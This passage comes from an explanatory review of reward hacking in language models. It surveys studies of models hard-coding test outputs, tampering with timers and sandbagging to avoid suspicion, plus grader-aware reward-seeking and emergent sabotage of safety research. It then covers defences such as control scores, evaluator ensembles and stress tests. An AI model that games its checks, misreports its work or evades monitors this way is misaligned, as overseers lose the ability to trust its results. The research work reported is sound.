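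Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human approval made their models' answers more convincing without making the models better at answering questions about long texts or at programming. After this training, evaluators with only a few minutes per answer accepted wrong ones more often, by 24.1 percent on the reading task and 18.3 percent on the programming task.

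### Passing tests without working code

A language model can get a faulty program past unit tests by hard-coding the expected outputs for the tests' inputs or by editing the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark that allows both. In clear cases, a language model judge was very good at detecting the cheating, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

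Models often turn to these exploits after honest work stalls. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to speed up a program that trains a model, Claude first made the program seven times faster. Further changes caused some tests of the program's calculations to fail, so Claude wrote the expected values into the code. In an OpenAI training run, a model hit an error involving Pandas, a standard data library, while repairing a software project. It made a dummy version of Pandas to get the tests to pass, then replaced 19 other files with dummies.

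Developers do not always notice reward hacking. Sakana AI built an agent to write faster code for graphics processors, with a checker that ran a reference program first and compared the two outputs. One of the agent's programs did no calculation and reused the memory where the reference program had left the answer. Sakana missed this, and outside researchers found it after the agent's release.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found attempts at reward hacking in between 1 and 2 percent of o3's runs before OpenAI released the model in April 2025. The runs used tasks from HCAST, which tests general autonomous work, and RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. One RE-Bench task was to write a fast program for computing running totals on a graphics processor. The scoring code, which o3 could read, checked the program's output against a reference solution and timed the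 run. o3 immediately decided to copy the reference solution's output, and described this as a "cheating route" in a code comment. It later tampered with the timer, which let it record any speed.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported hacking in 39 of 128 o3 runs on RE-Bench, or about 30 percent, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST. METR thought the difference was probably due to RE-Bench letting the model see the scoring code. The hacking does not seem to come from a failure to recognise what users want, because when METR described this kind of behaviour to o3 and asked whether it matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times.

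Thaman (2026) tested 13 models for the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* and found an explicit rationale in the written reasoning for 72 percent of hacking episodes, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Hacking rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which hacked far more than DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model that had less reinforcement learning. But according to The Decoder, the models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested seldom flagged their cheating in their written reasoning and rarely admitted to it afterwards. One model, stuck on a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

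A model can score well and get poor results without having reasoned about its grader. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of simple grid games in which the visible reward leaves out something the designers care about. In one game, the visible reward penalises a hazardous shortcut only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points of visible reward but only 13 on the hidden measure. However, all four models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, whereas a model that reasoned about supervision would have taken it only when unobserved.

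Another of the games is a small boat race. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single reward tile, even as it wrote in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. The loop resembles that of the boat in the lagoon, but it earned only 9 points, while a Qwen3 model that completed laps earned 24. Because the prompts did not mention the goal or the reward, the loop was probably a mistake and not a hack. Çağatan and Zhao found stronger evidence of hacking when they trained smaller models on the visible reward, which rose without any improvement on the hidden measure.

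### Lower rates in the newest models

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures for four recent models with others from the same test that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

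| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent with Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5. The Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash models are smaller and cheaper. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad and includes crossing boundaries as well as fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team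 was still using. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but it also sells evaluations to some of those developers.

Serious incidents can happen even when average rates are low. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the dataset site Hugging Face while trying to beat the test. Users also report problems in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which an automatic classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 328 as sycophancy. These complaints are unverified, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how often people used agents with no incident.

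The rate at which agents cheat when working alone may also be a poor predictor of how often they cheat in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. When these agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work.

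Labelling a cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. Nearly every agent copied a cheat that the record marked as accepted, and most copied one marked as rejected. After an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34 percent of agents cheated. An agent that cared only about what the grader would accept should have stopped once the cheat was rejected, so some of this is probably plain imitation.

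### Giving models contrasting beliefs

A model that rarely cheats in tests may have learned to do what users want. Or it may have learned *reward-seeking*, which means choosing actions by reasoning about what the grader will reward. A reward-seeking model would also rarely cheat in tests, because graders now penalise cheating that they can detect. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards the right thing, but a reward-seeking model may behave quite differently when the grader is wrong or absent.

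Reward-seeking also differs from a habit that training happened to reward. For example, some coding agents keep announcing success too early, even after a user has made clear that this is unwelcome. This looks more like a habit than an attempt to please anyone, because an agent that was trying to please would change its behaviour when it got evidence about what people wanted.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures this distinction by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour follows. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt does not work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with the users, reasoning that graders would reward this.

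So the researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, changed the model's belief through fine-tuning. They used a language model to generate about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's automatic grader prefers, for example, double quotation marks in code. In a second set of documents, OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained one copy of the model they were studying on both sets, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences and never how AI models behave, so the trained models had no behaviour to imitate.

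The documents need to give the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences, so that the model has to side with one of them. In early trials the documents gave only one party's view, and models assumed that others shared it. One model that the researchers had trained to please the leadership learned from the documents that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

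The score for quotation marks is

log-odds of double quotes when the grader prefers them − log-odds of double quotes when the leadership prefers them,

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). A positive score means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds help when a model already uses one style almost always: a rise from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.70 to the score, while a rise from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41.

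To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. They then applied it to checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favoured the grader over users and leadership more than earlier ones did. The score changed much less when the contrast was between two other parties, such as users and leadership. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, and not just to the documents in general.

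Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor that it would be honest about a coding task, but could then complete the task only by breaking that promise. In each case, the leadership's preference in the documents was the opposite of the grader's.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
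|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint's 9 percent would look excellent in an ordinary honesty test, but its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. The absolute rates are harder to interpret, because on the early checkpoint both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably by bringing honesty to mind. The comparison between the two columns is less affected, since both sets discuss honesty. The strength of the trend in the coding tests also varied between evaluations.

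Training a model to cheat has a similar effect. Versions of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

Safety training reduces at least the visible behaviour. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the model is told to give an odd or even number, while a field labelled "reward" indicates that the other kind will score. The late o3 checkpoint followed this hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released version of o3. The late checkpoint sometimes followed it even when told that a person would review its reasoning, a warning it treated as a bluff. It usually ignored the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the idea of a reward and not just to a conspicuous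 hint.

People still disagree about whether safety training removed the tendency or only hid it. In the discussion of that test, one commenter argued that o3 probably improved mostly for the right reasons, since OpenAI is unlikely to have trained it on puzzles like this one. The reply was that the released o3 still hacks, and behaves better partly because it recognises alignment tests. Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, says Claude models behave differently from the o3 checkpoints because of safety training, and expects a Claude checkpoint without it to behave much like the o3 ones.

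This affects how to read Gray Swan's table, because a safety test is also a grader. Models newer than o3 show signs of the problem too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some in which the model's written reasoning never mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues did not test the models that now lead Gray Swan's ranking, so those models' low rates could reflect real improvement, better recognition of tests, or both.

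### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research give a reason for caution to developers, who often hope that a wider range of training tasks will make a model generalise better. Their paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be anything that some of a model's attempts have and others lack, such as cheating or reasoning about the grader.

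Evolutionary biology has a simple formula for one such pressure, selection. Suppose a share p of attempts have the trait and earn an average reward of r₁, while the rest earn r₀, and the average over all attempts is r. If training makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its reward, one round changes the share by

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)/r.

If attempts with a trait earn a reward of 0.9 and those without it earn 0.5, a trait found in 1 percent of attempts rises to about 1.8 percent, and one found in 50 percent rises to about 64 percent. The formula does not depend on why the attempts with the trait score better, so a useless habit that happens to accompany good answers spreads just as a useful one does.

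Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a developer has 2,000 training steps, and every 100 steps of earning reward double a strategy's weight relative to ordinary attempts. A shortcut that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 1 in 100, and reasoning about the grader, which works everywhere, starts at 1 in 10,000. If all 2,000 steps take place in one environment, both strategies double 20 times and the shortcut stays about 100 times as common. If the developer spreads the steps evenly over 20 environments, each local shortcut doubles only once, to 1 in 50. Reasoning about the grader still doubles 20 times, so its weight grows about a millionfold and it accounts for over 99 percent of attempts.

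The example assumes that a habit of thinking about graders transfers fully between environments and earns as much reward as the shortcuts specific to each one. Either assumption could be wrong. A model that has to work out a new grader each time may often guess incorrectly. Varied training also strengthens honest work if doing the task honestly earns the same reward in every environment.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to prevail. The threshold is nearly a straight line when variety is plotted against starting probability on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

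Training in a variety of environments seemed to keep EleutherAI's models from learning individual exploits, but it would reinforce a general strategy of looking for the verifier's weakness, if a model ever tried one. The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because the later checkpoints had more training of every kind. A test would hold the amount of training fixed and change only the number of environments.

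### From shortcuts to sabotage

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a problem more serious than cheating on coding tests, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They started from a pretrained model, one that had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They taught it about reward hacks, either by training it on documents that described them or by putting hints in the prompt. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments they knew to be exploitable, taken from Anthropic's production runs. One hack was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests never ran.

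The researchers tracked six measures of misconduct, including how the model described its goals, whether it would disrupt a monitoring system, and whether it would sabotage safety research. All six rose at about the time successful hacks passed 2 percent of training episodes, although nothing in the training rewarded such misconduct. In a comparison run on the same environments, a penalty for hacking kept the model from learning to cheat, and the measures did not rise.

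In the sabotage test, the model worked as a coding agent on a project to detect reward hacking. It tried to undermine the work 12 percent of the time, and the detectors it built were 65 percent as effective as those from a normal model. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it kept misbehaving in agentic tasks.

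*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* also reports that models trained to imitate examples of fairly harmless hacks, without reinforcement learning, became more willing to carry out hacks that caused serious harm and required evading oversight. According to Faisal, Anthropic again found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to show more serious misalignment.

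Learning to hack does not always lead to broader misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS and Kimi models that learned to hack reliably without hints, and found no egregious misalignment as a result. OpenAI ran two of Anthropic's six tests on checkpoints from its o3 run and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning, even though reasoning about graders had increased during training. However, successful hacking had stayed very rare in that run, so there was little hacking that could have led to wider misalignment.

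The starting model is one likely reason for the disagreement. Anthropic began with a model that had no settled character as an assistant, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov began with finished models whose developers had already trained them to behave well. A few thousand steps of cheating may change an established character less.

The models were also introduced to the exploits in different ways. Anthropic's documents and prompts presented them as reward hacks, so the model may have learned to classify itself as a system that cheats. Models that come across an exploit on their own may treat it as an odd but acceptable way to finish the task. Anthropic's results support this explanation, because the misconduct largely disappeared when the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, even though the model hacked as much as before. Because the experiments differ in all these respects at once,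 it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed.

Tests for malicious goals can miss a milder change, such as the one Højmark and colleagues found in hack-trained versions of gpt-oss-120b. Such a model may have no malicious goal and still break a promise when it predicts that the grader would reward it for doing so.

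## Building evaluators that are harder to exploit

The most direct way to reduce reward hacking is to improve the evaluator. Sometimes a better formula is enough, as with proper scoring rules for forecasts. Usually some flaws remain, so developers need to notice when a policy has found one and make the others harder to reach.

### Control scores

Developers can monitor the training of language models with control scores, which chemists used to check their molecule optimisers. If a control score falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, the developer should stop training or find out why.

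*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a cheap judge model with a stronger one while training models to answer medical and scientific questions. The cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, checked each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "well-organized", and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o mini and the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, graded the trained model's answers to separate test questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

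Yang and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, because a fixed difference in strictness cannot cause this. The size of the gap between the scores means little, since a strict judge and a lenient one will disagree from the start. The stronger judge's errors might also change as the policy changes, so the researchers examined the answers directly and found that the policy had drifted towards repetitive templates.

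Running a leading model at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a cheaper warning sign in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In two runs with a weak training judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when scores from a panel of three leading models peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The measure can show that useful learning has stalled, but not what the policy is learning instead.

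Control scores also help developers choose between evaluators. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares reward models for agents that operate a computer, and checks with fixed rules whether each task was done. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate rose 4.2 points more under one reward model's scoring than under the fixed rules. For another reward model, the gap was 25.0 points.

A good control score measures the same thing as the proxy without sharing its flaws, which is hard to arrange. In *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026), researchers optimised molecules on one binding score and rescored the best with another. Their method beat a competitor on the second score, but the rank correlation between the two scores was below 0.3. With agreement that weak, a poor control score may mean only that the two programs measure different things.

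Two scores can also agree for a bad reason. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studies programs that a language model writes to help another model do tasks. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, these programs scored almost perfectly even on held-out types of task, because the model that wrote them had built its own knowledge of the benchmark into them. That knowledge helped on the held-out tasks as well as the others.

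### How a control score wears out

Even a good control score loses its value if developers use it to make decisions. Suppose a developer has 50 versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 86 percent, and picks the one that does best on the same 200 test cases. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calculates that the winner will score 91.2 percent on average. In a simulated example, the chosen system scored 92.0 percent on the reused cases and 86.0 percent on 200 fresh ones. Choosing the winner was a form of best-of-n selection with the test score as the evaluator, even though nobody trained on the test cases. A control score becomes a second proxy in the same way, though more slowly, when developers use it to decide when to stop, which reward model to keep or how large to make the KL penalty.

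*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains this by how much each check reveals. After k yes-or-no answers about the held-out data, an analyst could have seen any of 2ᵏ sequences of answers, and each could lead to a different next test. If any single test chosen in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading the analyst, choosing the test after ten answers raises the upper limit on that chance to about 0.1 percent. After twenty answers, the limit exceeds 100 percent and so guarantees nothing.

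Their remedy is to reveal less about the held-out data. In one of their methods, a program compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they don't, the analyst gets the held-out result with carefully chosen noise added. The number of checks the held-out set can support then grows exponentially with its size, provided that few of them uncover overfitting.

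Computing the control score on new questions protects against lucky samples but not against a flaw in the score, because the kind of answer that fools a judge on old questions will fool it on new ones too. Developers who have the resources should therefore keep two different kinds of control score, one to watch during training and one to check only at the end.

### Combining several evaluators

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and random noise, and describes hacking as optimisation that raises the bias. Combining scores from evaluators with different errors should leave less for a policy to exploit.

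The method of combining reward models' scores can determine whether an exploit wins. Suppose three models each give an honest answer 6 points, but give an exploit 14, 3 and 3. The exploit wins on the average, 6.7 to 6, because one model's large error outweighs the other two scores, but it loses on the minimum, 3 to 6. A third method subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. If the penalty is half the variance, the honest answer stays at 6 and the exploit falls to −6.8.

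Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three methods with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They used a larger reward model to measure true quality, and in some experiments they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. With these noisy labels, choosing the answer with the highest average score from up to 12,500 candidates eventually reduced true quality, while the minimum and the disagreement penalty prevented the decline. In reinforcement learning, those two methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The drawback of the minimum is that one overly harsh model can give a good answer a low overall score.

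Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after working with human preferences. They found that ensembles worked better when their reward models were built from separately pretrained language models than when the models shared pretraining and differed only in later training. On a summarisation task, answers chosen by the separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting model's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. Using the ensemble's minimum score did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores. The mislabelling in the earlier experiments was random, so it could affect each model differently. Real preference data probably contains more errors that every model learns.

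Some exploits worked against the whole ensemble. In one set of human preference data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully about borderline answers, but may all make the same mistake about the answers far from their training data that optimisation tends to produce.

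A 2026 theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows that, as the number n of independently drawn reward models grows, a policy optimised against their average approaches the policy that the average of infinitely many such models would produce, with an error proportional to 1/√n. This is the ideal policy if the models are right on average, but otherwise their shared bias remains. For example, if each model's individual error has a standard deviation of 1 and all of them overrate lists by half a point, averaging 100 models reduces that standard deviation to 0.1, but the average still overrates lists by half a point.

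The theorem covers the average, not the minimum, and its guarantee weakens under strong optimisation because the remaining error is multiplied by a constant that can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weight shrinks. With scores between −5 and 5 and a penalty weight of 1, the constant can reach 22,000.

Later experiments also found errors that evaluators shared. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. With the model acting as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed as the model filled its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the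 correct answer". Averaging the rewards from four different models made training smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the trained model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

Yang and colleagues tried a kind of ensemble that needs less computation, randomly leaving out some of a rubric's criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is absent. The same reduced rubric applies to all answers to a question, so their scores remain comparable. With an 8-billion-parameter model and about half of the criteria dropped, the control score on science questions averaged 57.4 percent late in training, compared with 50.4 percent under the full rubric. Reward hacking continued, but more slowly, with the control score falling 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. The same method did not help one of the smaller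 models on medical questions.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping them together, which improved the control score further.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

An accurate evaluator can still fail if the policy can read or alter it. In METR's tests, o3 hacked far more often on the set of tasks where it could usually see the scoring code.

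AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises its users to put the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see, check that the program has not changed outside the editable section, and reject programs that use commands to access the operating system or inspect other code. It also suggests running each program twice on the same input, since different outputs may mean that the program is exploiting randomness. A program that finishes within microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer.

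These measures take little effort, though Google Cloud gives no figures for how well they work. Hiding the tests can also make honest work harder, because programmers often use failed tests to learn what is wrong. Secrecy also leaves the flaw in place, where an agent can still find it. The boat-racing agent found the lagoon by trial and error, without ever reading the game's scoring code.

### Testing the evaluator for weaknesses

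Developers can look for flaws before they train anything. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to predict the effect of a reward model from the starting policy's answers alone. The developer scores a sample of answers with both the reward model and a trusted evaluator. Each answer gets a weight of

exp(proxy score / β),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The weighted average of the trusted scores is then the true value that ideal training would reach.

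In the earlier example of careful, showy and bad answers, the average true value started at 6. The formula predicts 8.1 for β = 5, 8.5 for β = 2 and 8.0 for β = 0.5, so the developer can see the rise and fall without any training. The method needs a trusted evaluator, and it only accounts for answers that occur in the sample. An exploit that the starting policy produces once in a million answers will almost certainly be missing from a sample of 1,000.

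A second approach changes an answer slightly and watches the score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, call theirs the *Evaluator Stress Test*. It makes five versions of an answer with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, while keeping the meaning and nearly the same length. It makes five more that keep the format but paraphrase the content or reduce it to the key information. The judge scores them all, and the test calculates

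drop from format changes / (drop from format changes + drop from content changes).

A result above 0.6 suggests the judge was mainly rewarding the format. In one of the paper's examples, a good summary lost 0.08 points from format changes and 0.15 from content changes, which gives 0.35.

Akter and colleagues say that the formula always gives a number between 0 and 1, but this holds only if neither drop is negative. In their example of an exploit, the format drop was 0.31 and the content drop was −0.12, because the score rose when the content changed. The result is 1.6, which still triggers the alarm. If the format drop had been 0.10, the result would have been −5, which would not have triggered it.

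The full detector combines this test with two others. One tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with people's, and the other looks for right answers with invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues tried the detector on 1,200 answers that people had labelled, from models trained on four kinds of task. The abstract reports a precision of 74.2 percent (the share of flagged answers that were really exploits) and a recall of 78.6 percent (the share of exploits that were flagged). Those figures match the results for summaries judged by GPT-4, but several tables give 71.7 and 75.2 percent for the whole set. About 17 percent of the answers were exploits, so at the whole-set rates the detector would catch about 154 of 205 exploits and wrongly flag about 61 other answers. That is accurate enough to prompt an investigation, but not to penalise individual answers automatically.

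The detector typically raised an alarm three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. When Akter and colleagues used these alarms to trigger either a change of judge or penalties for formatting, the model's win rate with human raters rose from 52.1 to 60.4 percent. The tests added 2.1 percent to training time.

In simulated environments such as Atari games, the equivalent test changes details such as the physics settings, because a reward that depends on a simulator bug should disappear when those settings change. The detector for these environments reached 78.4 percent precision and 81.7 percent recall on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. But some of its components compare the proxy with the true objective, which developers usually cannot measure during training.

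The stress test misses exploits that survive a change of format. Alone, it caught only 12 to 18 percent of confident fabrications, flattering answers and invented citations, while the full detector caught 71 to 75 percent, mostly by detecting when the judge and people began to disagree. A policy can also learn to evade the test. When Akter and colleagues trained models with a description of the test and told them to keep exploiting the judge, precision fell to 65.9 percent and recall to 68.7 percent. Adding the other detectors and a judge hardened against manipulation improved the results, but the hardened judge also improves detection when models are not attempting to evade detection.

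### Constraints that cannot be traded away

Developers often discourage bad behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the score. If breaking a rule raises the score by 5 and the penalty is 3, the total still rises by 2, so optimisation favours breaking the rule. A penalty of 6 turns that gain into a loss of 1, but the policy still gains if it finds a violation worth 8. If the score has no upper limit, no fixed penalty is safe. This happened in chemistry, where greasy molecules scored high enough to outweigh the synthesis penalty.

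Google Cloud warns that AlphaEvolve may find solutions that score higher by ignoring a constraint. It first recommends making the penalty much heavier. If that fails, it suggests stating in the problem description that solutions which break the constraint are invalid whatever they score. That statement only instructs the model that proposes the programs, so it is safer for the evaluator to enforce the rule as well. Google Cloud recommends this for programs that contain forbidden commands, which should receive no score. The fragment check for ether0 and the reliability limits in DyRAMO work the same way.

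A hard constraint needs a check that a program can apply reliably, and the policy can still exploit whatever the check allows. The constraint also gives no credit for coming closer to meeting it, so a group of answers that all break it provides no training signal. Penalties therefore suit qualities that matter by degree, such as length, while constraints suit actions that no gain in score could justify, such as editing the tests.

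Google Cloud warns that when a score adds up several weighted parts, AlphaEvolve may raise whichever part is easiest and ignore the rest. It advises lowering that part's weight, and finding the right weight may take two or three trial runs.

### Checks against reality

All these methods compare one imperfect evaluator with another. At some point somebody has to make the molecule, ask an expert or look up the right answer. Such checks are too slow or expensive to run on every output, but a few may be enough.

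Rentschler and Roberts repeated their mathematics experiment but showed the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems. With answers to 10 percent, accuracy stayed stable through the long training that had previously ended in collapse. With answers to 1 percent, accuracy fell only slightly, a better result than from adding three extra evaluators.

The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few checks were enough. Suppose a persuasive phrase raises the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 90 to 99 percent on ordinary problems, which adds about 0.095 to the reward. When the evaluator has an answer showing that the solution is wrong, it might put the probability at one in a million, which lowers the reward by 13.8 compared with a right answer. If this happens on 1 percent of problems, the average loss is 0.138, more than the phrase gains elsewhere. A reward that ran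 only from 0 to 1 would need more frequent checks. The policy also could not distinguish the problems that came with an answer from the rest. If it could, a reward-seeking model might be honest only on those with an answer.

Checks on an evaluator are most useful when developers use the failures they find to repair it. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge marked a criterion as met but all three models on their panel disagreed. In 36 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not say, and in the rest it accepted a related but different point. A weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as a strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. This suggests simple repairs, such as splitting a criterion that asks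 for two things into two.

A better judge cannot make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. After a policy was trained with the strong judge, leading models preferred its answers to the starting model's when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the starting model's when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Detecting this problem requires judging answers without the rubric from time to time.

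### The objection that patching never ends

The history of ether0 is a reason to doubt these methods. When FutureHouse blocked one implausible kind of molecule, the policy produced another. If every repair leaves some flaws, and a stronger optimiser searches for them more thoroughly, developers will have to keep patching the evaluator and will eventually fail to prevent exploitation.

One reply is that an imperfect evaluator is good enough if exploits are harder to find than honest solutions, because training may end before a rare exploit has spread. A patch can therefore be worthwhile even if it only makes an exploit rarer.

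Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of judges supports this. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. During training on medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak judge and stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The strong judge had exploitable flaws throughout, but training with it still rewarded real improvement. Longer training might still have produced a decline.

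The reply is weaker for models that can reason about their graders, because they may work out an exploit that they would never have stumbled on. But greater ability also makes honest solutions easier to find, so a stronger optimiser will not necessarily exploit the evaluator more. That depends on whether the task or the exploit gets easier more quickly as ability grows, which probably differs from task to task. Making exploits rare is not enough where a single one could do serious harm. If a task is impossible, even a rare exploit is easier to find than an honest solution, so the developer has to repair the task or remove it from training.

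## Limiting how hard the score is optimised

A developer who can't remove every flaw from an evaluator can still limit how far training exploits the remaining flaws. The methods in this section mostly restrain the optimiser rather than change the evaluator. They can work without anyone recognising an exploit, but a restraint that blocks bad outputs will usually block some good ones too.

### The KL penalty

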